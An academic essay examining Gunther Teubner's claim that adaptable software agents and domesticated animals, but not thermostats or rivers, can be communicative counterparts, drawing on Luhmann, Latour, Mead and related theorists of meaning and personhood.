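# Which non-humans can be communicative counterparts: the case for adaptable software agents and domesticated animals

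## The question and the concepts it needs

A communicative counterpart is someone or something whose contributions to an exchange one takes as answers and not merely as effects. Two people in conversation are counterparts to each other. Sociologists and legal theorists disagree about whether any non-humans can be counterparts and, if so, which ones.

Which of these four can be the other party in communication: a dog, a software agent, a thermostat or a river? When a woman calls her dog across a park, the dog stops, looks back at her and comes, or doesn't. A software agent, meaning a program that acts on someone's behalf, negotiates the purchase of printer paper by turning down one price and proposing another. A thermostat switches the heating on when the temperature falls below 19 degrees. A river rises after heavy rain and floods the meadow beside it. All four react to something, and people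 adjust their behaviour to all four.

The legal theorist Gunther Teubner (2007) argues in *Rights of Non-humans?* that interaction seems able to succeed only with non-humans to which people can ascribe a capacity for "proto-meaning". The sociologist Kai Lorentzen uses this word for what the non-human contributes to an interaction in which the human contributes meaning. Teubner names two kinds of non-humans that meet this condition, adaptable software agents and domesticated animals. A dog therefore qualifies, as does a software purchasing agent that changes its conduct with experience, but a thermostat or a river, neither of which is among his examples, would not qualify.

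Whether he is right depends heavily on what communication is. Teubner takes his account of it from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described society as a web of communications rather than a collection of people.

### Communication as three selections

*Unlocking Luhmann* (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, 2021), a glossary of Luhmann's theory, defines communication as the unity of three selections: information, utterance and understanding. Each is a selection because something else could have been selected instead. Luhmann rejected the everyday view that communication transfers a message from one person to another, because a speaker who tells somebody something does not lose it.

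In the paper's example, someone says that it is raining. The information is that it is raining, selected from everything else she could have mentioned. The utterance is her act of saying so, for which the hearer holds her responsible and for which she may have reasons, such as answering a question or wanting to stay at home. Understanding happens when the hearer distinguishes what she said from the fact that she said it, and only then has communication taken place. People can also hear a grumbling stomach and conclude that somebody is hungry, but this isn't communication, because nobody holds a stomach responsible for having chosen to say something.

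Now suppose that the dog is back at home, barking at the front door. His owner takes the bark to mean that there is a visitor outside. That is information for her only because the dog might have stayed silent or asked for food instead. The sociologist Dirk Baecker, in *Who Qualifies for Communication?*, traces this point to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who held that a message carries information only in relation to the other messages that could have been sent. A dog that barks at everything therefore tells his owner very little. The utterance is the dog's act of barking, which she takes as aimed at her. She understands when she distinguishes the information from the utterance, and she acts on that understanding by going to the door.

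She could also have responded by telling the dog to be quiet. Luhmann's account allows both responses, because the next communication can take up either what the other party told or the fact that he told it. A rough practical test is therefore whether it makes sense to respond to the telling itself. If the dog is panting, his owner learns that he is hot and can fetch water, but it would be odd to ask him why he brought it up. The thermostat's click likewise lets her know that the room has cooled, but nobody who knows what a thermostat is wonders about its reasons for clicking. The farmer who sees the river rise responds only to the rising water, by moving his cattle. But when the software agent writes that 40 euros a case is its highest offer, the seller can take the figure at face value or suspect a bluff, and the suspicion concerns the utterance.

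The dog's bark is harder to recognise as an utterance than the agent's offer. Deutschmann (2014) points out that utterances are obvious in language, because speech and writing stand out as produced to tell somebody something. When signs follow a less distinct code, it can be difficult to recognise that anyone is uttering anything, so the dog's owner may mistake a reflex for a message.

Under Luhmann's definition, any understanding completes a communication, even a mistaken one. If the owner opens the door and finds nobody there, she and the dog have still communicated, whatever went on in the dog's mind. This makes the definition easy to apply, but I find it too permissive, and I doubt I am the only reader who would. A farmer who took the flood as the river's complaint about a new dam, and answered it, would also seem to satisfy the definition. The three selections alone are therefore not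 enough to draw Teubner's line.

For Luhmann, society consists only of communications, and human beings, with their bodies and thoughts, belong to its environment. Communication needs them, but they are no more components of society than a dog is, so not being human does not by itself prevent a dog from taking part. According to Teubner, however, Luhmann allowed only human beings and social systems such as companies and states to count as actors, and he held that artificial intelligence manipulates symbols without forming meaning. Baecker reports a more open conjecture, that communication, which now depends on human consciousness alone, might one day depend on computers too. Luhmann's readers did most of the work of extending his theory to animals and software agents.

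### Double contingency

Luhmann calls something contingent when it is neither necessary nor impossible, so it could have turned out otherwise. Double contingency, a term he took from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, is a situation in which each of two parties could act otherwise and chooses in light of what the other may do.

Ana and Ben reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. Each will go first if the other waits, but neither can see what the other intends to do. If both wait to find out, they stay where they are. Then Ben nods. The nod does not force Ana to move, but it suggests to her that he will wait, so she walks through. If they meet at the same door the next morning, she will half expect him to nod again, and he will expect her to expect it.

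In general, according to Baraldi and colleagues, each party's choice depends on the other's, and this circle breaks as soon as one of them makes a move that the other can observe. Expectations then form around that move. In Luhmann's theory, this is how a social system begins. The uncertainty never fully disappears, since Ben may be in a hurry tomorrow, but both now have a way of handling it.

The door, by contrast, may stick, and Ana may not know whether it will, but it does not stick because of anything it expects from her. In *Human Beings, Human Rights and Functional Differentiation*, the sociologist Gesa Lindemann (2010) says that people who deal with a person assume that the person has expectations of their own, which they have to anticipate and interpret. They don't have to do this when dealing with anything else.

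The river and the thermostat are like the door in this respect. Engineers may well be less sure of what a river will do than Ana is of what Ben will do, so the amount of uncertainty cannot be what matters. The seller chooses an opening price based on what the purchasing agent might accept, and the agent's next bid depends on the seller's last offer. When it is time to go home, the dog's owner hides the lead behind her back because she knows that once the dog sees it, he will expect to be taken home and keep his distance.

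Double contingency has a strict and a weaker sense, and which non-humans qualify depends on the sense used. In the strict sense that Baraldi and colleagues set out, both parties process meaning and each observes the other as someone who could choose differently. The dog would then have to see his owner as free to do otherwise, which is doubtful, and a simple purchasing program would almost certainly fail. For Teubner, people create a relation of double contingency when they treat a non-human as a party whose choices depend on theirs, whatever its inner workings. The dog and the program easily meet this weaker condition, but so does the sea if a sailor bargains with it. Teubner also refers to proto-meaning, which reduces the range of non-humans that qualify.

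### The person as an address

In ordinary speech, a person is a human being. García (2023), in *Sua cuique persona*, notes that contemporary social theory mostly follows this usage, treating "person" as equivalent to human being, individual or subject. He contrasts this with a reading of persons as social addresses, which is also how Luhmann used the word. In Luhmann's sense, a person is an address to which communication can be directed and acts can be attributed. It exists in communication, where people need to know whom they are talking to and who said what. Baraldi and colleagues stress that it is neither a body nor a consciousness.

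If the dog is named Rex, people in the household say that Rex stole the sausages, wants to go out, or never comes until the second call. They come to associate the name with a history and with expectations that he can confirm or upset, for instance by coming at the first call. The person Rex is the combination of the name, the acts people attribute to it and the expectations that go with them, as distinct from the animal the vet examines. Addressability is the corresponding property of being something to which one can direct communication and from which one can expect a reply.

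A person in this sense need not be human. Companies and states are persons, and Teubner quotes Lorentzen's remark that it varies historically whether gods, animals, spirits, robots or humans count as persons. In 1522 a church court at Autun, in France, put rats on trial for destroying the barley crop and appointed a lawyer to defend them. The lawyer argued so well over procedure that the rats won by default. Teubner counts more than two hundred well-recorded animal trials in western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries.

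It also follows that a human being can fail to be a person. Baraldi and colleagues give slums and favelas as the extreme case, where the rest of society may observe the inhabitants only as bodies, as a problem of survival, violence or disease, and no longer as people to talk to. They describe this exclusion without approving of it. Luhmann uses "person" to describe how communication treats someone, without implying praise.

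Lindemann and Baecker agree that modern society is unusually strict about who counts as a participant. Baecker writes that it stopped treating spirits, gods, devils, animals and plants as partners in communication and kept only human beings. In Lindemann's account, animals and machines in a modern society have effects, sometimes large ones, but these do not count as the actions of a social actor. She ties this to the division of modern society into fields such as law, politics, science and the economy, a division she thinks depends on the rule that only living human beings can be persons.

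Her restriction to *generally recognised* persons matters for the dog. A family does not give Rex a place in society by talking to him. If Lindemann is right, Rex could be a counterpart only at home, whereas Teubner expects non-humans to appear as actors in markets, politics and court.

### Social standing, moral status and legal personhood

To have social standing is to be someone or something that others in a society address and take into account. It is easily confused with moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake, and with legal personhood, which is the capacity, conferred by law, to hold rights or duties.

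Social standing, moral status and legal personhood can each occur without the others. Teubner's example of an actor without legal personhood is the social movement: governments negotiate with it and fear it, but in law it has no rights, duties or liability and cannot go to court. Nor does a movement plausibly matter for its own sake, apart from the people in it, so it has only social standing. A trout in a lake that nobody visits has only moral status, at least on the common view that a creature's capacity to suffer is enough for it. No one addresses the trout, and no court treats it as a holder of rights. A shell company that nobody has dealt with since it was registered has only legal personhood. It can own a building and a creditor can sue it, but it has no moral status, so winding it up wrongs no one.

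The claim about software agents and domesticated animals is primarily about social standing. Someone can accept that a software purchasing agent is a real party to a negotiation and still think that switching it off does it no harm. A legislature can make a river a legal person, as some have, without anyone supposing that the river answers when spoken to. A dog has moral status on most views whether or not it is a counterpart, so its capacity to suffer does not help show that it is one.

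### Where the claim comes from

The debate took place between about 1989 and 2006 in the sociology of technology and legal theory, mostly in German. Hans Geser opened it in 1989 with an article on the personal computer as a partner in interaction. Peter Fuchs replied sceptically in 1991 with an essay on whether communication with computers is possible at all. In 2002 Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer edited the volume *Können Maschinen handeln?* ("Can machines act?"). In that volume, Lorentzen tried to combine Luhmann's theory with that of Bruno Latour, the French sociologist who used "actant" for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what others do.

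The discussion of animals had a separate origin. Christopher Stone asked in 1972 whether trees should have standing in court, and the ecological movement and the spread of constitutional protection for animals kept lawyers interested in the question. In 2006 Malte-Christian Gruber published a book on the legal protection of non-human life, and in the same year Teubner combined the discussions of animals and machines. His examples of machines that people might treat as actors long predate conversational language models. They are ticket machines, contracting programs, automated trading in financial markets and the chess computer Deep Blue.

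## The argument for a limited class of counterparts

Teubner arrives at his two kinds of non-human by considering how Luhmann and Latour disagree about who can be an actor in society. Luhmann admits only human beings and social systems such as companies. Latour will consider anything that resists what people expect of it. Teubner finds Luhmann's position too narrow and Latour's too wide, at least for interaction, and places his limit between them.

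### Whom Luhmann and Latour admit

Luhmann's narrowness is surprising because, as Teubner presents his account, something becomes an actor when the society around it attributes acts to it, whether or not it has a mind, a soul or a capacity for empathy. The employees and shareholders of a company that sells paper all change over the years, so the company cannot be any particular group of people. It continues as a chain of communications, such as offers, invoices and board decisions. The chain becomes an actor when some of these communications describe it ("our company", "company policy") and people treat others as acts of the company so described. When the sales manager signs a contract, for example, the company has sold the paper. Markets turn firms into actors in this way. International politics does the same with states, since a territory can take part only if it is organised to communicate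 as a unit.

This account does not rule out a dog. The exclusion comes from three further conditions that Teubner says must hold before a society treats something as a person. First, people must presuppose that the other understands, in Luhmann's sense of the word. Second, they must presuppose that the other presupposes the same about them. Third, the social system in which this happens must be open to irritation by the other's contributions. Irritation is a disturbance from outside that the system takes up in its own terms, as when an office responds to an angry letter by opening a file.

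Negotiations between a supplier and the paper company easily meet these conditions. The supplier assumes that the company will notice if he bluffs and that it expects him to notice if it bluffs, and his own firm has staff and procedures for dealing with whatever the company sends. The river fails the first condition. Rex is a harder case. His owner has some reason to think that he takes her call as a call, but she would go well beyond the evidence if she supposed that he credits her with the same kind of understanding. Teubner concludes that humans and social systems meet the conditions but other non-humans do not.

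The conditions concern what people presuppose about the other party and how open they are to it. Taken literally, they would exclude very little, because people can presuppose what they like. They exclude the river only because Teubner adds that people need good reasons for the presupposition and look for credible signs of communicative ability. Fuchs asked about the ability itself in his 1991 essay. According to *„Hello World“* (Harth and Lorenz 2017), he wanted to know whether computers could take part in communication as human consciousness does, which would require them to distinguish utterance from information. He firmly concluded that the technology of his day could not. But he allowed for a second kind of communication, in which only one side is conscious, and the seller's negotiation with the purchasing agent fits that description well.

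Teubner also offers a historical reason for Luhmann's position. Companies and states have acted so successfully as collectives that their success justifies treating them as persons, whereas the old personification of rats and the new one of computers have no such record. This explains how organisations came to count as communicative counterparts, but it does not show that nothing else could.

Latour asks for much less. In Teubner's account, Latour's actants are non-humans to which the apparatus of science has given a voice, and they must at least show "recalcitrance", a resistance that existing knowledge cannot overcome. Suppose that engineers build a dam and their model predicts that the meadow downstream will stay dry, but it floods. The engineers disagree about the cause and cannot tell the ministry whether to build a second dam. The river is now an actant, though it would have remained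 a thing if it had behaved as the model predicted.

Latour's motive is political. The ecological crisis has made it much less certain what governments should do, and he asks whether people may have to experiment with treating some non-humans as actors. He proposes to admit only some candidates. Teubner describes a procedure in which somebody presents the candidates, people debate them openly, and a formal decision admits some and rejects those that cannot coexist peacefully with the rest. The river's recalcitrance makes it a candidate, and people then decide whether to admit it.

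Jansen (2016), in *Who is Talking?*, argues that such a broad definition of an actor makes it hard to tell who is acting. He is objecting to the Montreal School, a group of communication theorists who follow Latour and define an actor as anything that makes a difference in a situation. On that definition, an arrow that points the way is an actor. Jansen asks whether the train, the TGV, the railway company SNCF or he himself gets him to his destination when he travels by rail in France. All of them make a difference, so the definition can't be used to pick one out, and somebody has to choose. The definition also fails to separate actors from acts, since when Ben nods at the door, both he and his nod make a difference.

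Recalcitrance is a little more selective, because it excludes things that behave as expected, such as a train that runs on time. But in the dispute about the flood, the clay under the meadow may have departed from the model's predictions as much as the river did. The engineers therefore cannot use recalcitrance to decide which of the two, if either, they should regard as the other party.

### Personification as a way of coping with uncertainty

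Teubner begins by asking why people personify things. Economists answer that it saves costs when many parties have to contract with one another, and lawyers that it allows a church or a corporation to outlive its members. These answers explain why people personify organisations, but not why somebody would treat a chess computer as an opponent. Teubner proposes that personification lets people act when they cannot see how their counterpart works.

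It does so through three presumptions, which he also calls fictions. The first is that the other party is a black box. A seller of printer paper cannot read a software purchasing agent's code, so he ignores its inner workings and learns from its responses. He asks for 45 euros a case and sees what it bids.

The second presumption is double contingency. The seller now asks what the agent will do in light of what he does, rather than what causes the bids.

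The third presumption, addressability, is the most far-reaching. People assume, as they would of a human, that the other is free to choose, wants to preserve itself, has a view of the world, and can understand and communicate. The seller writes "this is my final offer" and intends the agent to take it as a threat to walk away. Teubner relies on Geser's 1989 article for this presumption.

The seller is no more certain than before, but he is now unsure which question to put to his partner rather than what the mechanism will produce. He can do something about this new uncertainty because he knows how to deal with partners who may refuse. He makes an offer, watches the reaction and reconsiders.

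Teubner notes the resemblance to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. But while Dennett is concerned with predicting rational action, Teubner is concerned with how people orient their own action, whether or not anyone involved is rational. Someone playing against the chess computer Deep Blue may be unable to predict its next move, but still finds it easier to choose their own if they treat it as an opponent.

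This is a plausible account of what the seller and the chess player do, but the three presumptions are not equally demanding. Engineers who open a sluice and measure the water downstream treat the river as a black box without personifying it. Personification begins only with double contingency, and addressability then adds far more than most dealings with machines require. Teubner writes that the three "usually" go together, and he later drops most of the third. He also remarks that personification is one strategy among many and works only under certain conditions. A limit on counterparts would need those conditions, but he does not list them at this point.

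Learning machines raise a separate difficulty for the second presumption. Hippe (2024), in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme*, quotes the sociologist Elena Esposito, who says that people dealing with a learning algorithm face choices that could have gone otherwise, but that these choices come from other users rather than from the machine, which only processes and presents them. Esposito compares this with a mirror, which shows an image only when something stands in front of it. If the purchasing agent has learned from ten thousand earlier negotiations, a seller who cannot get it above 40 euros is facing the stubbornness of earlier buyers. Hippe extends the point to the developers, whose expectations also influence what the system does.

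This does not undermine Teubner's immediate purpose. Double contingency is a presumption, so the seller can rely on it when bargaining, whoever the agent's stubbornness came from. But the source of the stubbornness does cast doubt on the idea that the other party is the agent rather than a crowd of absent people. Rex does not raise this doubt, because when he sees the lead and keeps his distance, the reluctance to go home is his own.

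### Extending the strategy beyond organisations

Teubner's next premise is that there is no compelling reason to attribute acts only to human beings and social systems. This is partly a matter of consistency. If a society makes actors by attributing acts to them, and has done so with companies, which are chains of messages without minds, then the lack of a human mind cannot disqualify a dog or a program.

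Luhmann could reply that a company, unlike a dog, consists of communications among people, so somebody can always understand a letter sent to it. There is no such person in Rex's case. This is a good reply, and Teubner concedes its main point. He says it makes sense to presuppose highly developed communicative capacities in organisations and states, but that doing so for other non-humans, such as trees, would be contrary to fact.

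Teubner therefore lowers the conditions instead of claiming that dogs and programs meet them. Following Latour, he no longer requires reflection, a view of the world, empathy, understanding in Luhmann's sense or even the ability to communicate. He keeps only double contingency. To play chess with Deep Blue, a player only has to treat its moves as choices that depend on his own, and he never has to ask whether it understands chess. To make a contract with a machine, according to Teubner, it is enough to know what questions to ask it and to answer the questions it asks. Lawyers once worried about where the meeting of minds was when a passenger bought a ticket from a machine on a tram, but they still found ways to make the passenger pay.

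In a footnote, Teubner considers the objection that the passenger deals with the tram company and the machine is only the medium. He agrees that the machine is not a party to the contract, but asks whether it acts as something like the company's agent, especially where it enters the contract only under certain conditions. This reply works better for the purchasing agent, which accepts some prices and rejects others, than for a machine that sells every passenger the same ticket.

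The second half of the premise is that personifying non-humans is a political necessity for the future. Even if this is true, it does not affect which non-humans can be counterparts. A government may have excellent reasons to treat a river as a partner even if it gets no response from the river.

### The sentence that sets the limit

If double contingency is the only requirement, a river qualifies as a counterpart just as a dog does, since people can presume double contingency with anything that behaves unpredictably. Teubner grants that treating all kinds of natural objects as actants may make practical and political sense, but in his view successful interaction seems possible only with those to whom people can ascribe a capacity for dealing with proto-meaning, "i.e. actually to adaptable software agents and domesticated animals".

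Teubner states the limit only in this sentence and a footnote, which cites a page of Lorentzen's chapter "Luhmann goes Latour" and mentions that Gruber's book draws a similar distinction. He introduces the idea with "probably" and twice writes "seems". The word "actually" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the two kinds are in fact the only ones or, since Teubner is German and *aktuell* means "current", that they are the only ones at present. The second reading fits better with his remark elsewhere in the lecture that the number of non-human actors has varied through history with the way societies are organised. On that reading, his list is for 2007 and others could add to it.

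He is surely right that resistance is not enough. In an exchange, each side has to respond to what the other has contributed, and something can resist strongly without doing so. When the meadow floods, the engineers learn that their model was wrong, but the river has not replied to anything they told it. The engineers ask one another questions and use the water level to help decide between the answers. The purchasing agent's bid of 40 euros, by contrast, is a response to the seller's demand for 42. If the seller had asked for 50, the agent might have broken off the negotiation.

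It does not follow that only adaptable software agents and domesticated animals make such contributions. Teubner does not defend either adjective separately. He comes closest to giving a reason for "adaptable" when he discusses contracts and observes that a program which learns can change its own instructions and send messages that the person behind it never contemplated. Its offers then no longer simply carry out that person's intention, so there is some reason to regard the program as their source. But his ticket machine does not learn, and it still meets his standard for contracting because it asks questions and accepts answers. Either the ticket machine is a counterpart and adaptability is unnecessary, or successful interaction takes more than asking questions and accepting answers, but Teubner does not say which.

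He gives even less argument for "domesticated". The rats of Autun were wild, as were the wolves, weevils and locusts on his list of animal defendants. Their trials show that a court can treat animals as parties without interacting with them. They do not refute him, because the rats never came to court and nobody there exchanged anything with them. But a wild raven that learns to trade found objects with a neighbour for peanuts would be a counterexample, unless it counts as partly domesticated.

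Others have started from similar theories and drawn the line elsewhere. Baecker, as Harth and Lorenz summarise him, requires a participant to have independence (it can form its own expectations and memories), self-reference (it can distinguish itself from others) and complexity (it is opaque enough to surprise them). Almost anything with these properties would qualify, and a wolf seems to have them as much as a dog does.

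Jansen's criterion is whether those who communicate treat something as having its own way of relating to the world. A sheet of paper used to record a medical test does not meet this criterion, but the test itself may, because it presents a view of the patient. The criterion is narrower than whether something makes a difference, but Jansen deliberately does not restrict it to any class of beings, so gods, demons and organisations can all meet it.

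Rammert replaces the single threshold with three levels of agency: causation, contingency and intentionality. Teubner cites this scheme with approval. Dogs and adaptable programs might both belong on the middle level, which covers things that could act otherwise. Wolves might belong there too, so this level may not separate domesticated animals from wild ones.

None of these criteria covers exactly Teubner's two classes. The selection depends on proto-meaning, which Hippe has since adapted to argue that learning systems choose within a limited range.

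### Reading a bark or a bid as an utterance

Later in the lecture, Teubner gives a test for whether humans and non-humans communicate in the strict sense or people merely talk at things as if they were persons. The test is whether the people involved can identify events that they understand as the non-human's utterances and that contain some information. If they can, he says, a genuine social system arises between the two.

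Teubner concludes that the "answers" people receive from adaptable software agents and domesticated animals meet the requirement. Rex's bark at the door and the agent's offer of 40 euros both meet it, because people can respond to the act of telling as well as to what they are told.

Teubner takes the general form of the test from a 1996 article by Fuchs. An event becomes part of communication when a later event treats it as the utterance of some information, so that further events can follow on from either the utterance or the information. Teubner says that the non-human's communicative capacities are a fiction, but that this does not matter as long as its contributions keep the communication going.

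Lorentzen calls the resulting communication asymmetric, but the writers he cites explain the asymmetry differently. Geser describes actor fictions that have social consequences, because people behave differently towards a computer once they treat it as an actor, even though they invented that actor. Raymund Werle, who contributed to the same 2002 volume as Lorentzen, describes an actor on one side and an actor fiction on the other. Fuchs finds the asymmetry in the greater demands on understanding. Lorentzen holds that the two sides exchange meaning for proto-meaning, so the non-human does contribute, though less than the human.

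The choice between these versions affects whether the class of counterparts can be limited. If the other side of the exchange can be entirely fictional, as Geser's and Werle's terms suggest, people can invent one for a river as easily as for a dog, and there is no reason to exclude the river. Only Lorentzen's version gives a reason for a limit, since some things may have nothing to contribute. Teubner cites all four authors in support of his view but doesn't mention this.

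Esposito doubts that people hold the fiction very firmly in the case of computers. According to Harth and Lorenz, she accepts that people can communicate "with" a computer while they are absorbed in the exchange, but says that on reflection they know it is a machine and do not try to avoid boring or insulting it. She adds that somebody must eventually understand the computer's output. Harth and Lorenz object that this lets human minds decide whether communication has occurred, whereas in Luhmann's theory only the communication that follows can show it. Their example is a book recommendation from Amazon. By the time the customer presses the order button, the recommendation has been understood in the sense Luhmann's theory requires, however little she knows about how the algorithm produced it.

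### The problem of prayer

Teubner compares communication with non-humans to prayer, which he calls the most famous borderline case of communication. Luhmann had written that communication with God testifies, for itself, to the existence of the other, and Teubner adds "whatever His reality status". People pray without first establishing that somebody is listening, and the communication itself creates the fiction of a listener. Teubner intends the comparison to make it easier to accept that people also communicate with dogs and programs.

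The comparison makes it too easy to qualify as a communicative counterpart. If a farmer prays for rain and it rains, he learns that the drought is over, takes the rain as God's way of granting his request, and gives thanks. Information, utterance and understanding are all present. If it stays dry, he can take the silence as a refusal or a test of his patience, so prayer qualifies as communication without any observable reply. So does the case of the other farmer, who took the flood as the river's complaint about a dam. Fuchs, as Teubner quotes him, describes a technique of attribution for interpreting *any* event as behaviour and endowing it with double contingency. If non-humans become parties to communication in this way, the class of counterparts is not limited.

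Harth and Lorenz come close to accepting this result. In their view, once communication treats something as communication, the question of what produced the contributions should remain open. They would even give up double contingency as a minimum condition, because nobody can observe it directly. They argue this for computers, but the same reasoning applies to rain, since the farmer's thanks follow on from the rain just as the customer's order follows on from the recommendation.

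Teubner could keep his test for communication and add a condition for successful interaction, that the other's contributions actually depend on one's own. This is better than abandoning the limit, or denying that prayer is communication and so losing his comparison. His account of persons in Luhmann's sense supports the added condition. They are the points at which a society keeps in contact with processes outside it, and he insists that they are not just fictions, fairy tales or superstitions without external support. Enquiries made in communication disturb such a process, its answers disturb communication in turn, and each round affects the next.

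The seller's dealings with the agent have this form, but the farmer's prayers, as far as anyone can observe, do not. The difference would show if the replies were swapped for others. If the seller received bids the agent had made in another negotiation, the exchange would soon break down, because a bid of 38 euros makes no sense once he has come down to 37. If Rex behaved this afternoon exactly as he did yesterday, whatever his owner called out, she would notice within minutes. But if Thursday's rain had fallen on Tuesday, the farmer would have given thanks two days earlier and gone on praying as before. A believer may hold that God sent the rain because of the prayer. That belief is consistent with the argument, which requires only that no one can observe the connection.

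This answer defends the limit against the example of prayer, but Teubner does not give it himself. It also restricts his claim that it does not matter if the other's capacities are fictional, because there must now be a real process on the other side that responds. How people treat a non-human is therefore no longer enough to settle whether it can be a communicative counterpart.

The answer also admits more things as counterparts than he wants. The outside processes he has in mind include "non-human processes in nature or technology" as well as people, and a river that engineers repeatedly dam and measure is in constant contact with them. To exclude the river, one has to add that a counterpart responds to what people tell it and not merely to what they do to it. Rex comes when his owner whistles, although the whistle does not push him, whereas the river changes course only when it is physically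 forced to. A thermostat is harder to classify, because turning its dial from 19 to 21 degrees both tells it something and moves its parts.

### How trees and rivers get in

Teubner brings things that cannot be counterparts into society through Latour's hybrids, which are associations of human actors with non-human actants. The river can behave in ways a model did not predict, but it cannot answer questions at a public hearing or agree to a compromise. Double contingency alone would give it no way to take part in such situations. In an association with anglers and hydrologists, the river supplies the resistance and the people speak and negotiate. Teubner, quoting Lorentzen, says the "distributed intelligence of social systems" compensates for what the non-humans lack.

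Teubner acknowledges the objection that this is simply a return to human actors, since people do all the visible acting. He replies that the non-human members influence the human ones strongly and continually, a point he credits to Werle. For example, if anglers are campaigning for a fish ladder and a dry summer leaves the river too low for fish to reach it, they have to campaign for water instead. Over time such an association acquires preferences and interests that differ from those of any member. The people in it act on its behalf, as managers act for a company, and may likewise be tempted to pursue their own interests. Teubner expects remedies from company law and court procedure to help here too, such as formal duties for directors or the check, in class actions, on whether those who sue really represent the group.

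The reply succeeds only if "strong influence" means more than making a difference, so Jansen's complaint applies here too. Stamps have a strong influence on a stamp collectors' club, but few people would call the club an association of humans and stamps. Teubner's best example of a hybrid is electronic contracting in which no human takes part and the program plainly makes many of the decisions, but this example comes from the class he has already admitted as counterparts. The case is weaker for trees and rivers, because the anglers decide what the low water means for their campaign.

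Teubner nevertheless ends this part of the lecture with "Trees do have standing", in answer to Stone's question of 1972. He explains in a footnote that when somebody acts on behalf of an entity, the actor is the entity and not its representative. At Autun, for example, the rats won the case, although a lawyer pleaded it for them. This differs slightly from his view in the main text, where the actor is the hybrid. The tree itself gains standing on the footnote's account and belongs to a hybrid that gains standing on the main text's, but neither account requires the tree to reply to anyone.

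The limit to adaptable software agents and domesticated animals therefore restricts which non-humans can take part in interaction, and it also applies within hybrids. A shepherd and her dog form a hybrid in which each responds to the other, so by Teubner's test they communicate. The anglers and the river also form a hybrid, but only the anglers communicate, with one another and with the ministry, although the river continues to disrupt their plans.

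## Proto-meaning as a criterion

Teubner's limit depends on "proto-meaning", which he hardly defines. He quotes Lorentzen's description of hybridity as a "mutual exchange of meaning and proto-meaning", and adds that the term accounts for the asymmetry between the two sides. This defines hybridity, but it doesn't explain what the non-human's lesser contribution consists of, how to recognise it, or why a dog should have it and a river should not.

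Teubner's wording varies. When he sets the limit, he says the non-human needs a capacity for "dealing with" proto-meaning. Later he lists the "processing" of proto-meaning among definitions of agency, along with self-reference, consciousness, introspection, planning and the rational pursuit of interests. Since self-reference and consciousness are listed separately, proto-meaning is presumably neither of them.

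The way he uses the word narrows things down a little further. Proto-meaning has to be less than human meaning but more than Latour's recalcitrance. It also has to be something the non-human really contributes, or the farmer who prays for rain could find it in the weather. Within these bounds there are at least four ways to fill the term in, and five cases help to compare them:

- Rex barks at the front door.
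- A vervet, a small African monkey, gives the alarm call that vervets use for leopards.
- A honeybee dances in the hive, which indicates to other bees where she found food.
- A thermostat clicks and switches the heating on.
- A text-producing program answers a customer's letter.

A reading of proto-meaning that supports Teubner's argument should include Rex, and the program if it adapts, but exclude the thermostat. It should also provide some reason for treating wild animals differently from domesticated ones.

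### Mead's gestures and symbols

The prefix "proto" suggests a stage before meaning proper. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead described such a stage in *Mind, Self, and Society*, published from his students' notes in 1934, after his death. In his example of a dog fight, one dog tenses to spring, the other shifts its stance, and the first changes position in response. Mead called the beginning of an act a gesture when another animal responds to it before the act is complete. He called the whole sequence a conversation of gestures.

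In Mead's view, a dog's growl has a meaning because another dog responds to it as the start of an attack. The growling dog doesn't have to think about what its growl will do to the other. Meaning here is a relation between the gesture, the response and the act that the gesture begins, and it exists whether or not anyone is conscious of it.

A gesture becomes a significant symbol when it evokes at least roughly the same response in the one making it as it does in others. Someone who shouts "Fire!" in a theatre hears the shout as the audience does and is ready to head for the exit too. She knows what she is asking people to do because she is already disposed to do it herself.

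Proto-meaning could then be the meaning a gesture has when others respond to it but its maker does not respond in the same way. This fits the asymmetry between Rex and his owner well. When she calls "here", she understands what she is asking him to do. When he barks at the door, she goes to open it, but nothing suggests that hearing his own bark prepares him to open it.

The vervet's call is also a gesture, although it looks more like a symbol because the caller and its hearers may all run up a tree. Mead's condition requires the call itself to arouse the response in the caller, but the caller is running from the leopard and would presumably have run even if it had stayed silent. The bee's dance is a gesture too, because other bees act on it, but it is a poor example of a conversation. The bees that follow it fly off to the food, and the dancer need not adjust to anything they do.

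This reading runs into trouble with machines, because Mead was writing about organisms. If only organisms can have proto-meaning, the thermostat fails, but so does every software agent, which removes half of Teubner's list. Without that restriction, the purchasing agent passes, because the seller can treat a low bid as the beginning of a withdrawal and adjust his price. Unfortunately, the thermostat also passes, because when it clicks, the owner takes the click as the start of the heating and turns the dial down, and the thermostat switches off again. The text-producing program passes too. It even has something like a speaker's ability to hear herself, since it takes its own earlier words as input for the next ones, though philosophers disagree about whether it means anything by them.

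On this reading, domesticated animals also have no advantage over wild ones. A wolf and a hunter stalking each other adjust move by move, just as the two dogs do.

### Luhmann's horizon of possibilities

Since Lorentzen was trying to join Luhmann to Latour, a reader might expect his term to build on Luhmann's concept of meaning. Labraña and Billi (2022), in *Hacia una sociología cósmica* ("Towards a cosmic sociology"), explain that concept as the difference between what is actual and what is possible. When Rex brings the lead and his owner says "later", she could have said "yes" instead, and she can still say it in an hour. Her answer makes sense only against the possibilities she did not select, which Luhmann calls its horizon. Even someone talking nonsense cannot escape the horizon, because nonsense is recognisable only by contrast with sense.

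Luhmann thought that minds and social systems both work in this way, which lets them affect each other without merging. A thought never enters a conversation directly, but a person can turn it into a remark that others understand as a selection. He added that the physical world can influence communication only through brains and the conscious minds that depend on them, and he took these minds to be human. Labraña and Billi object that this restriction does not follow from his definition of society as a system of meaningful communications.

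One could therefore define proto-meaning as selection without awareness of the horizon of alternatives. Rex selects a bark when he could have whined for food, and his owner learns something by comparing the two. Rex himself presumably does not consider the whine.

This reading is too broad if the human supplies all the alternatives, because almost anything then makes selections. Heating that is on could have been off, and a river that is high could have been low. The selecting must therefore also depend on something in the non-human. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's distinction between trivial and non-trivial machines helps here. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. The output of a non-trivial machine also depends on an internal state, which its earlier operations may have changed.

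A thermostat set to 19 degrees is close to a trivial machine, since it switches on whenever the room is cold enough. Rex, by contrast, may bark at a new postman for a week and then stop. Whether a vervet calls or a bee dances also depends on more than the presence of a leopard or food, and a bee that has found food does not always dance. So the non-triviality criterion excludes the thermostat but not the vervet or the bee.

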